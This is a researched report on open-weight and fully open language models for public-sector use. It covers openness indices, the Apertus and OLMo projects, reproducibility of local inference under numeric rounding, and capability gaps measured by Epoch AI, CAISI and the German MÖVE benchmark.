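### Grading openness

*The Model Openness Framework* (2024), published by the Linux Foundation, sorts 17 components into three classes, each of which includes the one below. The lowest covers the finished model, including its weights and architecture. "Open Tooling" adds the code for training, running and evaluating it. "Open Science", the highest, also requires the datasets, the code that prepared them, a research paper and checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training).

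The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, wrote a pass-or-fail test for open-source AI. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes the proposed version as 11 of the framework's components plus licensing requirements. The final version, from October 2024, requires the weights, the code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but it doesn't always require the data themselves. A model trained on confidential hospital records could pass, even though outsiders couldn't search those records for test questions.

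*Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) proposed 14 dimensions of openness, which became the basis of the European Open Source AI Index. In August 2026 the index listed Switzerland's Apertus second and Ai2's OLMo fourth. Salamandra, from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, and GPT-SW3, from AI Sweden, were much further down, so publicly built models are not necessarily fully open.

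The open-source label has legal value in the EU, because the AI Act exempts some free and open-source models from certain duties. The index's founders say the Act doesn't define openness properly, which tempts developers into what they call open-washing, where a developer puts an open-source licence on one component and claims the exemption for the whole model.

Artificial Analysis (2025) launched an index that gives up to three points for each of six items. Its specification supplies most of the grades below:

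| Item | GPT-5 and 5.1 (closed) | DeepSeek V3.2 (open-weight) | OLMo 3 (fully open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Licence for the weights | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Disclosure of training data | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Licence for the data | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Disclosure of methods | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Training code | 0 | 0 or 1 | 3 |
| **Total out of 18** | **1** | **8 or 9** | **16** |

Two of DeepSeek's grades follow directly from the rules. Its MIT licence earns 3 because it has no meaningful limits, and its code can score no higher than 1 because the training pipeline is incomplete. OpenAI gets its single point for an API that hides the model's raw reasoning. OLMo loses two points for a minor shortcoming, which is that anyone who reuses its data must credit the source.

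DeepSeek gets about half the marks without disclosing its data because its licence is generous. An agency that cares about one item should therefore look at the score for that item rather than the total. Artificial Analysis doesn't treat a score of 18 as a target, since some data may be suitable for training but not for publication.

### Apertus and the canton of Ticino

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released the language model Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano, and the telecoms company Swisscom is a strategic partner. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that the training data came from 1,811 languages and that about 40 per cent of it was not in English.

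The team's data policy relies on robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells automated crawlers what they may copy. The team applied the opt-outs in force in January 2025 to older copies of the web, so if a newspaper began blocking AI crawlers in 2024, its articles from 2019 were dropped too. The team also filtered out personal information and used a training method called the Goldfish objective, which skips some tokens so that the model is never trained to reproduce a whole passage word for word. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that the method suppressed verbatim recall even of text that appeared 128 times in training.

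The clearest government user of Apertus is the canton of Ticino, whose staff translate confidential documents between Italian, German, Ukrainian and other languages. They are allowed to use online tools such as DeepL, but must remove any sensitive details by hand. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes a replacement that runs in the canton's own data centre, with about 100 employees as its first testers. A local company, Artificialy, built it by fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus.

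On Artificialy's own benchmark, the finished tool scored 94 per cent, against 91.4 for Meta's Llama Scout. A fairer comparison uses Apertus before fine-tuning, when the small model scored 90 and the large one 92. Apertus was therefore about as good at this task as a well-known open-weight model, and the finished tool's higher score came from fine-tuning.

Ticino would have had confidentiality without the switch, because Artificialy's earlier translation tool, which used Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, could also run locally. The switch gave the canton knowledge of the training data. Rudi Belotti, who runs systems and user support there, said the canton could be sure that the data were not proprietary or copyright-protected. That claim is too strong, because most writing on the web is under copyright and a missing opt-out isn't permission. The writer of an article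 also may not control the robots.txt file of the site that published it. Still, outsiders can check and challenge what the Swiss team did, which they can't do for Mixtral.

CSCS (2026) announced the current version, Apertus 1.5, on 24 July. It accepts images and audio, reasons better and follows instructions more closely. CSCS also began hosting it for Swiss academics, and the team has released 16 compact models for smaller machines. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports more than four million downloads from Hugging Face, but the project's community lead knew of only about 70 outside deployments.

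Singapore's SEA-LION project built one of its models on Apertus. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that researchers needed to know exactly what data the developers had used, and that few models allowed this.

### Weaker models and less data

Apertus is clearly less capable than competing models. An engineer at Artificialy, which sells products based on it, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best US models at launch. In the team's own published benchmarks, the 70-billion-parameter version scored well below open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. The Zurich agency Liip tried Apertus in ZüriCityGPT, a search tool that answers residents' questions. It found version 1.5 more useful than the first but still worse than commercial models at basing every part of an answer on the sources, and had not used it for any client.

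Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, replies that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". That is a good answer for Ticino's translations, but a less persuasive one for ZüriCityGPT, which could give a resident the wrong date for a permit deadline.

Openness itself causes some of the gap. Teo said that a truly open developer has to give up some data, and that the model is worse as a result. Publishing a dataset also lets anyone with a copyright claim search it for evidence, and may spread personal details that were buried in an old web page. A developer can reduce these risks by filtering the data, as the Swiss team did, but that leaves less to train the model on.

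Some data are lawful to use but not to publish. IBM licensed the data for its Granite models and released the weights, but the public can't see the data. Licensing deals with the copyright complaint, but outsiders still can't check the training data for test questions. A licensed dataset and a reliable audit might be enough for an agency worried mainly about whose work a model used.

Publishing a model's training data doesn't make the model fair. Ibrahim (2025), in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*, reported that the Swiss model Apertus reproduced biases already found in large commercial systems. Researchers can look for the cause in its published training data, but someone still has to find it and retrain the model.

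### OLMo and the cost of keeping up

OLMo comes from Ai2, a nonprofit that the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. Its paper *Olmo 3* introduced models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters in November 2025, along with their data, code and checkpoints. Ai2 called the larger reasoning model the strongest fully open one it knew of. That model narrowed the gap with Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba, despite training on only about a sixth as many tokens. The improved OLMo 3.1 followed in December, after another 21 days of training on 224 processors.

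The newest language models in the programme are much smaller. Olmicro, released on 30 November 2026, is a set of five models ranging from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, which researchers can use to compare how abilities develop at different sizes. It will be more useful to universities than to government agencies such as benefits offices.

The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia are paying Ai2 $152 million over five years to build open models for science, with $77 million coming from Nvidia. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) argues that this money achieves more than a company's spending because other teams can reuse the experiments as well as the finished model. Ai2 estimates that exploratory work can take up 82 per cent of a training effort. If a second team could skip half of that work, it would save about two-fifths of the cost.

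Even so, someone has to pay for the initial work, and the cost keeps rising. Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026 to work on larger models. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Within weeks, Microsoft hired Farhadi and Hanna Hajishirzi, who had co-led OLMo. People familiar with the matter told GeekWire that Ai2's main private funder was expected to favour practical applications over building open models, though the funder said its plans were still being developed.

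Nathan Lambert, who worked on OLMo's later training stages and has also left, wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that fully open recipes for those stages were "falling further behind". He still strongly supports open research, which makes the admission more convincing. An agency that relies on OLMo shouldn't assume a much better version will arrive every year.

### A charity's laptop and a city's missing language

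mySociety, a British charity that runs websites for contacting politicians and requesting official documents, tested whether a small organisation could use such a model. mySociety's *Running open LLM models* describes trials of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. In one, the model wrote readable descriptions of groups of survey responses, some of which contained personal information. A 4-bit version just fitted on a laptop's graphics processor, so the responses never left mySociety's machines.

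In the other trial, the model judged whether Wikipedia links suited sentences from parliamentary debates. The debates were already public, so mySociety rented a server at about $0.80 an hour. Running it for an hour a day would cost about $24 a month, and running it around the clock nearly $580. The work was slower and more fiddly than with OpenAI's API, and the prompts needed more detail, but the results were useful.

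mySociety is frank about which benefits come from where. Any open-weight model would have kept the survey private, and the charity already uses a fine-tuned Llama to flag immigration correspondence. Its reasons for preferring OLMo are mostly ethical, to do with copyright and its own commitment to open source.

Cities may have a more practical reason to build their own models. Greater Boston has more than 40,000 speakers of Cape Verdean Creole, and the city must offer services in that language, but Google's free translation tools don't support it. Data & Society's *What If Municipal Governments Built Their Own AI Models?* proposes that cities pool their data, computing power and engineers. They could work through the GovAI Coalition, which San Jose founded after Google ignored its questions about privacy in 2023. Speakers of the language would help check translations and could sit on a board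 that decides whether a trial continues.

The plan is less ambitious than the title suggests. Google's platform needs more than 30,000 pairs of translated sentences to improve its model meaningfully, and the cities might have only 1,000 between them. Data & Society therefore suggests that fine-tuning an existing open model may be better than training a new one. That would suit Boston, but the city would still depend on whoever built the original model.

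### Whether openness spreads power

That dependence is central to a critique by David Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, published in *Nature* in 2024. They accept that openness can make AI easier to inspect, reuse and extend. But they argue that openness by itself does little to weaken a few companies' dominance of the industry, because those companies still control most of the computing power, data, skilled labour and software tools needed to build large models. Companies can also benefit from outside work on the models they release, and use the language of openness to argue against regulation.

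Public projects are still uncomfortably dependent on large technology companies. Nvidia supplies the processors and about half the money for Ai2's science programme, and Microsoft could hire away Ai2's leading researchers within weeks. The Swiss team had a public supercomputer but still built its training code on Nvidia's Megatron-LM.

Defenders of fully open models can answer that a public body may benefit from them even if they don't change the whole industry. If the Swiss universities abandoned Apertus, Ticino could pay any competent company to retrain its translation tool. An open-weight model with a permissive licence would also give the canton most of that freedom. The published data and code matter more to people who want to build new models, and there will be few of them unless governments also pay for computers and staff.

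## Does running a model locally make its results repeatable?

A university that runs a downloaded model on its own server avoids the retirements and unannounced updates of closed models, because its copy of the weights stays the same. But a model's output also depends on rounding, which varies with the hardware, the software and the number of other requests on the server. Without precautions, a local model may well word a long answer differently when given the same prompt again, even at temperature zero.

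### How rounding changes a word

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision. The common 16-bit format BF16 has no value between 1 and about 1.0078, so anything in between rounds to the nearer of the two. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders:

(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0043, which rounds to 1.0078

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1 + 0.0027, which rounds to 1

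In the second line, the 0.0016 disappears when the computer adds it to 1, and the 0.0027 is too small to change the result by itself. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

A language model adds up thousands of products to get each of its internal numbers. A graphics processor splits such a sum into parts, adds up each part and then combines the results. For speed, the software splits the sum in different ways depending on the type of processor and the batch size (the number of requests that the server processes together). A different split changes the order of addition, which slightly changes the model's probabilities.

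At temperature zero, differences in token probabilities between runs matter only when two tokens nearly tie. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent in one run. In another run, it gave "know" 46.64 per cent and "have" 46.65 per cent. The software picked the more probable word each time, so the two answers differed at that point. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the answers could also differ.

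Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how often near-ties occur and how far the probabilities shift between types of processor. Their figures imply a chance, p, of very roughly 0.3 per cent that a change of processor alters any given token. For an answer of L tokens,

chance of a different text = 1 − (1 − p)^L

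This comes to about 95 per cent for an answer of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.3 per cent for a one-token topic label. If the ministry sorted its 20,000 consultation responses again on another type of processor, about 60 labels would change, or more if many responses fell between two topics.

### A thousand identical requests

For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open-weight Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. It set the temperature to zero, let each answer run to 1,000 tokens, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both correct.

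Thinking Machines found that results varied because the batch size changes with how busy the server is. The common explanation had been that a processor's many units finish their work in an unpredictable order, but the company found that this hardly ever matters in practice. When it repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times, the result was the same each time. It then rewrote the operations to add numbers in the same order for any batch size, and all 1,000 answers in its test of the new version were identical.

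A ministry with its own server can control how requests are batched, unlike a customer of a hosted service. If it sends the same requests in the same batches to an otherwise idle machine, it should usually get the same answers. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) repeated runs with the same type of processor, software, weights format, number of processors and batch size. The probabilities generally matched to the last bit, even on different physical processors of the same type.

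Running a model locally does not always make its results repeatable. Cankaya traced some random results to one routine for running quantised models. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) got different texts when they repeated the same request on NVIDIA's H100 processor, until they switched off a default component. The ministry should therefore run a sample twice before relying on its server to give repeatable results.

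### Moving to another machine

Researchers who repeat someone else's study often have different processors. Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, which differed in the type of processor (two types), the number of processors (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one reasoning model in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, or nearly three problems. The length of its answers to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. In FP32, its accuracy did not vary.

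The 9-point figure is an extreme case, because each problem in such a small test is worth 3.3 points. On a test of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points in BF16, even though its output text differed between set-ups for 99.6 per cent of the problems. Some outputs still differed in FP32. Yuan and colleagues give the share as 2.2 per cent in one place and 5.8 per cent in another.

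Cooper and colleagues compared three types of NVIDIA processor by running three models on four tests. In BF16, the output text differed on at least one of the processors for between 31 and 100 per cent of problems.

A model whose results do not depend on batch size can still give different answers when the number of processors changes. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports tests of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model in 12 set-ups with one to eight processors. The model gave 12 different answers to each AIME'24 problem. With batch-independent operations, it still gave almost eight on average. It gave a single answer only after its results were also made independent of the number of processors.

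### What exact repetition costs

Exact repetition usually slows a model down, because the software can no longer add numbers in whichever order is fastest. Researchers have reduced this slowdown considerably since 2025, partly by accepting weaker guarantees. BlockLock, from Qi and colleagues, fixes the batch size and the space each request takes up, so it works only within one hardware and software set-up. LayerCast, from Yuan and colleagues, stores weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32, which makes rounding errors much smaller but doesn't remove them. ReproFuse, from Cooper and colleagues, fixes the order of most additions.

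| Method | When the text stays the same | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-independent operations (Thinking Machines) | Other requests change | 42 to 55 seconds for a job that normally takes 26 |
| Batch-independent mode in vLLM, a popular serving program (tested by Qi and colleagues) | Other requests change | More than twice the normal time |
| BlockLock (Qi and colleagues) | Other requests change, but not the batch size or processor | 5 to 7 per cent more time in vLLM |
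| LayerCast (Yuan and colleagues) | Nearly always, across processors and batch sizes | 34 per cent less memory than full FP32, which itself doubles memory and time |
| ReproFuse (Cooper and colleagues) | All but one problem in a test across three processor types | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast |

Doubling the time would matter little to a ministry that sorts consultation responses overnight, but running a busy public chatbot could then require buying twice as many processors. The method in *LLM-42* (2026) limits the slowdown by checking only the requests that need exact repetition, so an agency could use it for benefit decisions but not for routine drafting. It suits research less well. *CoRun* (2026) reports that the method ran slower than batch-independent operations when every request needed to be repeatable.

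### Quantisation, templates and serving software

Rounding is only one reason why two copies of a model may give different outputs. Cankaya found that number format and quantisation changed a model's internal values more than processor type did, and that batch size had an even smaller effect. A ministry that shrinks a model to 4 bits per weight has in effect made a new model. It can repeat its own results with that file, but a colleague who downloads the original 16-bit version may not be able to reproduce them.

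Even switching between two 16-bit formats can change a model's answers. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran six small models in BF16 and FP16 on the same hardware, and between 49 and 100 per cent of prompts produced different texts. Serving programs often convert a downloaded model to one of these formats by default, so an official may not have chosen the format.

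A chat template is a short file that wraps the user's message in the markers the model expects. The template for Llama 3.2 also inserts the current date. Cooper and colleagues found that when their tests ran past midnight, the change of date alone made results on as many as 37.6 per cent of problems appear to differ between processors. On a local server, the official can open the template and set a constant date.

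Serving programs also split long prompts into pieces, reuse earlier calculations and guess several tokens ahead. *Vosti* (2026) points out that these choices are meant to affect only speed but can change the answer, even if the arithmetic routines are consistent. Software updates can also change the answer. When Cankaya moved from version 11.8 of NVIDIA's CUDA software to 12.1, a model's internal values changed by 1 to 5 per cent, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing.

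### The same weights at different hosts

An institution that rents an open-weight model usually can't see which number format, template or software the host uses. Two hosts may offer a model under the same name but differ in any of these. The risk is greatest with a routing service that picks the host, like the one used in the manifesto study by Higton and colleagues.

Answers obtained through such a service can vary between runs. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) put 60 economics problems, each in four versions, to 38 open and closed models through OpenRouter, five times each at temperature zero. Over the five rounds, the final answer changed on average about two times for every three questions. The experiment doesn't show how much of this variation came from changes of host, because rounding within a single host could also have contributed.

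A ministry could distinguish the effects of rounding from those of a host's setup by running its 500 labelled responses several times at each host and on a local copy. Rounding should change a few labels, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. If one host makes clearly more errors every time, it is probably using heavier quantisation or the wrong template. The ministry can then ask the host what it is running, or stop using it.

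### What needs to stay the same

Repeatability can mean that every output is identical, that totals and averages barely move, or that a study reaches the same conclusion.

A ministry counting opinions in a consultation needs stable totals. If rounding changed about 60 of 20,000 labels, the changes would go both ways and mostly cancel out, moving the count of opponents by perhaps ten. In the earlier example, a supplier's update moved it by 600. Local deployment therefore solves the larger problem, even if the ministry does nothing about rounding.

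Du and colleagues found a similar pattern with programming problems. A small Qwen model produced identical text in BF16 and FP16 for only 26.2 per cent of the problems, but its programs got the same pass-or-fail result on 97.6 per cent. A developer who wants working code can ignore most of the differences in wording.

Individual answers can change even when the total score barely does, however. On 100 mathematics problems, the same model got 27 right in one number format and 28 in the other, but 19 answers switched between right and wrong. That model was weak at this test, and a Llama model that got about two-thirds of the problems right switched on only 2 per cent. If the 100 problems had been benefit claims, changing the number format would have changed the decision for 19 people but barely affected the approval rate.

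To audit a decision about one person, an auditor needs identical output to confirm that the recorded system produced the recorded answer. The auditor should also check whether another answer was almost as likely, by running the case with other batch sizes or looking at the stored probabilities. Exact repetition would hide such a near-tie because it gives the same arbitrary result every time. If the decision changes with the batch size, a person should make it.

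Most studies mainly need their conclusions to be repeatable. To avoid relying on one chance result, Yuan and colleagues recommend doing many runs with random sampling and reporting the average with error bars. When they averaged 64 runs on AIME'24, the reasoning model's score varied by 0.37 points across six set-ups in BF16, compared with 1.72 points when they averaged 16 runs. For researchers who can do only one run at temperature zero, they recommend FP32.

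### What to record

A rerun is possible only if somebody kept the details. Cankaya's list covers the arithmetic, and Michaelov and colleagues add where and when the model was downloaded. Anyone who wants the same text also needs the prompt and the sampling settings:

| Item | Details to keep |
|---|---|
| Weights | A copy in the format used, its hash, source and download date |
| Software | Versions of the serving program, processor libraries and any custom code |
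| Hardware | Type and number of processors, and how they shared the model |
| Settings | Number format, temperature, random seed, length limit and batch size at each step |
| Prompt | The complete text after the template has added its markers and date |
| Output | The full answer, the time and, if possible, the token probabilities |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so an auditor can check that two institutions have the same model by comparing hashes instead of billions of weights. Batch size is the detail people are most likely to forget to record, but it is a single number per step, and recording it is unnecessary if the software gives the same results at any batch size.

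Someone outside the agency should test its records. Siddiq and colleagues found that the badges that conferences award for shared code and data often show only that the files exist, not that they run. An auditor doesn't need to rerun every logged answer. If 1 per cent of an agency's logged answers did not come from the system it recorded, rerunning 300 at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

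The processors used for a decision may be gone by the time an appeal is heard. Cankaya built a program that reproduces the arithmetic of several NVIDIA processors on an ordinary computer, and it matched the results of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to the last bit. The program is slow and does not yet cover the designs that most frontier models use, but with it, an agency may not need to keep old hardware running just to check old decisions.

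## How large is the capability gap on public-sector work?

The capability gap is the difference in performance between the best closed model and the best open-weight one. It is the main argument for paying for a hosted closed service. Researchers often measure it, but mostly on science, mathematics and programming tasks, which make up little of a ministry's work.

### The general gap in months and points

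From January to May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the leading model, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch compares models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day in the period, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap is the time between those two dates. Over the same period, the best closed model scored on average 8 points higher on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

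In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points, so the lag may have grown slightly. The point gaps can't be compared because the scale has changed. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 were about 7 points apart in Epoch's 2025 estimate but are less than 3 points apart in the 2026 data.

The four-month figure comes from a lenient test. Epoch resamples its benchmark results many times and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5 per cent of the samples. If the open-weight model had to score higher outright, the lag would be six months.

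Points can also be converted into months directly:

months behind = gap in points ÷ points the frontier gains per month

GPT-5.5 scored 8.2 points higher than GPT-5 and came out eight and a half months later, so the frontier was gaining about one point a month. At that rate, a gap of 8 points is about eight months, twice Epoch's headline figure. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, shows how both figures can be right. It scored 151.6, below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released five months earlier, and just above GPT-5 (150.0), released more than eight months earlier. Epoch's method counts from when the frontier passed the open model's score, not from when a closed model first reached about the same level. An agency that switched from GPT-5.5 to K2.6 would be going back roughly to the level of GPT-5.

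Epoch thinks its estimate may understate the gap for two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more for public ones. Developers of closed models also hold back some of their best models, although this matters little to an agency, which can't buy unreleased models.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its work on the subject, had no newer overall estimate by late November 2026. It included two narrower estimates, both larger than the overall one. The estimated gap was six to seven months on cybersecurity (October) and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly (September).

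### Different tests, different gaps

In May 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. It used nine benchmarks, including two that it kept private or obtained privately so that developers could not have trained on the questions.

Estimates of the gap can depend heavily on the choice of tests. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, had about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.4, a lag of 3.4 months.

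| Open-weight model | Tests | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Best available, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI's overall index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's overall assessment | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis's index, as used by yaroslavvb | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |

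The gap also changes sharply whenever a developer releases a strong model. According to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the best open-weight models scored 54 in April and GPT-5.5 scored 60. In June, on version 4.1 of the index, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and Claude Fable 5 scored 60. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reported that a month later Kimi K3 scored 57.1 on the same version and ranked fourth in the world, which reduced the gap with Fable 5 from nine points to about three. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, so the three-point gap applies to July and not to the end of the year.

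All these figures compare the best closed model with the best open-weight model. An agency also needs to know how far the best closed model is ahead of the best model it can afford to run, and whether either is good enough for the task.

### What an agency can afford to run

Kimi K3 is the best example of an open-weight model that few agencies could run themselves. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 1.4 TB at 4 bits each. The published files are slightly larger, and running the model requires additional working memory.

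K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it uses only some of its weights for each token. Its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the number as about 104 billion, less than 4 per cent of the total. This greatly reduces computation but saves little memory, because the next token may need different weights. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, also titled *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends connecting 64 or more accelerators (graphics processors or similar chips).

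Much smaller models have become serious alternatives. Willison (2026) compared Qwen 3.8 27B with models of 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters and called it "truly astonishing". He also noted that Artificial Analysis ranked the latest DeepSeek V4 Flash above a model with 428 billion parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Size of weights | Fewest 80 GB processors that could hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
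| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 54 GB at 16 bits | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 304 billion | 167 GB | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | About 1.56 TB | 20 |

Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics processor matched frontier models from no more than a year earlier. If that still holds, an agency with one good graphics processor is up to a year behind the best closed model, or very roughly 12 points at the rate above. The agency could narrow the gap by renting K3 from a cloud company, but it would then not be running the model locally.

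### A German test of office work

In *MÖVE* (2026), Dalerci, Michael and colleagues at Bundesdruckerei, the German government's security printing company, compared 39 models on German administrative tasks. They concentrated on open-weight models that an institution could run itself, and included two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, for comparison. They used commercial services for the closed and very large models and ran the rest on up to four NVIDIA A100 processors, mostly at 4 bits per weight.

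The models did three kinds of work:

- Summarising EU laws, Swiss court decisions, ministry publications and other official documents. The score averages two measures of similarity to a reference summary, a check of the facts, and the share of summaries written in German.
- Answering questions about a text that the model receives. The score covers factual correctness, similarity to a reference answer, whether the text supports every statement, and whether irrelevant material misleads the model.
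- Listing the topics of a document. The score compares the model's list with a reference list and penalises lists that are too long.

The open-weight models did at least as well as OpenAI's:

| Task | Best open-weight model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o Mini | Models in a statistical tie for first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Mistral Large 3: 0.780 | 0.763 | 0.770 | 1 |
| Questions | GPT-OSS 120B: 0.703 | 0.692 | About 0.69 | 16 |
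| Topics | Gemma2 9B: 0.671 | 0.641 | 0.638 | 7 |

Mistral Large 2.1, which the benchmark lists as proprietary, scored highest on questions, with 0.704. Most of these differences are too small to matter because the models are statistically tied. GPT-4o Mini had the highest average over the three tasks, 0.699, in a tie with nine other models.

Several of the strong open-weight models would fit on modest hardware. Microsoft's Phi-4, with under 15 billion parameters, matched GPT-4o Mini on summaries. Gemma2 9B came fifth overall, scoring 0.696, and needs less than 5 GB for its weights at 4 bits. Mistral Large 3 is an exception, with 675 billion parameters.

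MÖVE can't show how far a local model trails Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 on this work, because its two OpenAI models date from 2024. It does show that a general index is a poor guide to these tasks. Epoch's index puts a later version of GPT-4o about 10 points above Gemma 2 9B, more than the whole gap between open and closed models in early 2026. Yet Gemma 2 9B, which is about as old as GPT-4o Mini, scored slightly higher than both OpenAI models at listing topics.

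Part of Gemma's success came from following instructions about length. Models that wrote too much tended to score badly on topics, with a correlation of −0.88 between score and relative output length. Mistral Large 2.1, the best at answering questions, wrote 21 times as much as expected and came 28th. A ministry that noticed the problem could probably fix some of it with a clearer prompt.

Large models averaged 0.757 on summaries and small ones 0.646, but size was a poor guide to quality among the small models, which included both Phi-4 and the worst models in the test. Energy use differed much more than scores did. Mistral Large 3 used an estimated 27 times as much energy per summary as GPT-4o Mini and scored 0.010 higher, although the energy figure for OpenAI's model depends on a guess about its size.

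MÖVE also scored models on documentation and constitutional values, which most benchmarks leave out. Apertus 70B scored highest on documentation, with 38 out of 42 points, and the average was 26.9. No model's answers consistently opposed the values in Germany's constitution. European models tended to score highest on those values, but Dalerci and colleagues tested too few models from each region to be sure why.

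MÖVE used GPT-4o Mini as the judge for several measures, even though it was also one of the models tested. MÖVE compared it with two other judges and found no significant sign that any of them favoured its own answers. But the judges often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a text supported an answer was only 0.51 on Krippendorff's alpha, well below the 0.67 that researchers usually consider acceptable. The broad groups of good and bad models are probably right, but ranking third instead of sixth isn't a good reason for an agency to choose a model.

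### When a smaller model is good enough

A closed model's advantage on a difficult benchmark has no value to an agency if a local model already does the agency's task well enough. If a ministry needs 90 per cent of its topic labels to be right and a local model gets 93 per cent right, a closed model's 95 per cent may not justify sending the responses outside the ministry.

Fine-tuning can bring a small model up to that standard. *Laboratory-Scale AI* (Wolfe et al., 2024) tested whether small open-weight models could replace GPT-4 Turbo in government, research and healthcare, using a single cheap graphics processor. Fine-tuning on fairly little data made the small models competitive on specialised tasks. Newer models have overtaken the ones tested, so the study doesn't show how large the gap is now, but later results support the approach. In Ticino's translation project, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter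 version of Apertus scored higher than the 70-billion-parameter version did without fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning a model for a language seems to help less than fine-tuning it for a task. MÖVE included three SauerkrautLM models, which their developer had adapted to German, and none reached the top ten on summaries, questions or topics. This is weak evidence, because all three were based on models that were already old.

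Sometimes even the best closed model isn't good enough. In Moonshot's published results for K3, no model scored above 35 on SpreadsheetBench 2, a test of spreadsheet work. MÖVE tested whether models could tell if a German party would agree with a proposal. GPT-4o Mini and DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, tied for first, but were right only 67 per cent of the time. An official who relied on either would get about one position in three wrong, and would do better to look up the party's published answer.

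### Long tasks

Models increasingly work as agents, carrying out a series of steps with tools such as a browser or a spreadsheet. Small differences in reliability compound over many steps. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it finishes a 50-step task 61 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent per step, it finishes only 36 per cent of the time.

This may explain why GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.6 Sol by much more on long tasks than on short ones in Moonshot's results. GLM-5.2 scored 91.2 to Sol's 94.1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but 12.9 to Sol's 29.7 on AutomationBench, a test of automated work. An agency that looked only at the science questions would have greatly overestimated how well GLM-5.2 could process a case from start to finish.

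K3 scored 30.8 on AutomationBench, slightly above Sol and Fable 5. It also scored higher than both on one long programming test, but lower than Fable 5 on several others. Moonshot ran many of these tests itself and often used different supporting software for each model, so small differences mean little.

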